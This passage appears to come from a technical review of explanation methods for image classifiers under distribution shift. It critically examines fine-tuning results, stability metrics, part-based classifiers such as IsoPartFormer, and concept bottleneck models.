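Plain fine-tuning alone provides 3.59 of the 5.09 points gained on ImageNet-A. On sketches, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy, while the new method avoided this loss. This may be partly because the team used a lower learning rate, a quarter of the one it gives for its general fine-tuning. The new method also shows the network pictures with most regions missing, which might help the network recognise cluttered or partly hidden objects even if its evidence becomes no more consistent. Fine-tuning at the lower rate on pictures with randomly chosen regions missing would test both possibilities.

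Jiao and colleagues tested the explanations only on ordinary ImageNet photographs and flipped copies of them. The insertion score rose from 0.45 to 0.68, and the deletion score fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Both the training and these scores used regions supplied by LIMA, so the test was almost the same task the network had been trained on.

The paper's stability score compares the regions found before and after an image is flipped. It is an IoU with an extra penalty if the two regions together cover more than two thirds of the image. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, but much of the increase could come from the average region shrinking from 55% of the image to 31%. Two regions placed independently at random would score about 0.08 at the larger size and 0.18 at the smaller one. The paper also gives three different average sizes (24%, 31% and 37%) for what appears to be the same trained network,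 and its text still contains a drafting note about an unverified metric.

The results for CGC suggest that a more accurate network doesn't necessarily give better explanations. CGC was more accurate than the original network on all three hard sets, but in the tests on ordinary photographs its stability was slightly lower and its insertion and deletion scores were worse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the accuracy and explanation tests used differently trained versions of the network.

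### Parts that borrow from the rest of the picture

Part-based classifiers divide an object into regions, such as a bird's head and wing, and report how much each contributed to the label. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested whether that contribution comes from the part itself. In a vision transformer, each patch exchanges information with all the others, so the numbers stored for the wing may also reflect the head or the background.

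The team made several existing classifiers process each part alone, first with their original weights and then after retraining. The table shows accuracy on bird photographs.

| Classifier | Original | Parts alone | Parts alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The middle column exaggerates the problem, because these networks had never seen a part on its own. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, though a retrained network may use different evidence from the original one. In a second test, which needed no retraining, the team painted over a part with the picture's average colour. The part- and prototype-based classifiers still gave that part 66% to 86% of its original credit on average, so much of the credit must have come from elsewhere.

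The classifier IsoPartFormer processes each part of an image separately, except that parts can exchange information in pairs, and each pair then receives credit jointly. It scored 91.9% on the bird images, compared with 92.6% for a version with normal exchange between parts. But its explanations were much more faithful. The correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing that part was 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the version with normal exchange. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have selected the one with less faithful explanations.

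A pilot study with 33 people was less decisive. Participants picked the correct species from four options 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations and 40.4% of the time with Grad-CAM's. These percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, which would mean IsoPartFormer led by three correct answers.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested faithfulness directly, but their 11 image collections do not include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so both the accuracy and the explanations remain untested on these shifts. IsoPartFormer crops each picture to the object before classifying it, and cropping alone greatly improved other networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a comparison on that set should give every classifier the same crop.

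### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as "has fur", and then uses them to choose the label. Tests of these models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch seem to be rare, and research on other shifts doesn't settle whether the bottleneck helps. According to *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), comparing the same ordinary classifier with its bottleneck version on one data set can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the task and where one measures robustness.

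*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) covers artificially damaged pictures, changed backgrounds and medical images. Besides accuracy, it examines how the concept explanations change as the model adapts to the new pictures, although a change in the concepts doesn't show that the new ones are right.

Renditions would be a hard test because the correct concepts can differ from those in photographs. If a model labels a stone lion "lion" because it predicts "has fur", the answer counts as correct even though the explanation is false. If it correctly predicts "no fur" and then answers "statue", the explanation is accurate but the label is marked wrong. A tester would need people to label the concepts in each rendition, and would also have to change individual concept predictions to see whether the label changes too. Tomczyk's team notes that earlier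 studies found information about the label leaking through the concept layer, so even a correct list of concepts may not be what the model used.
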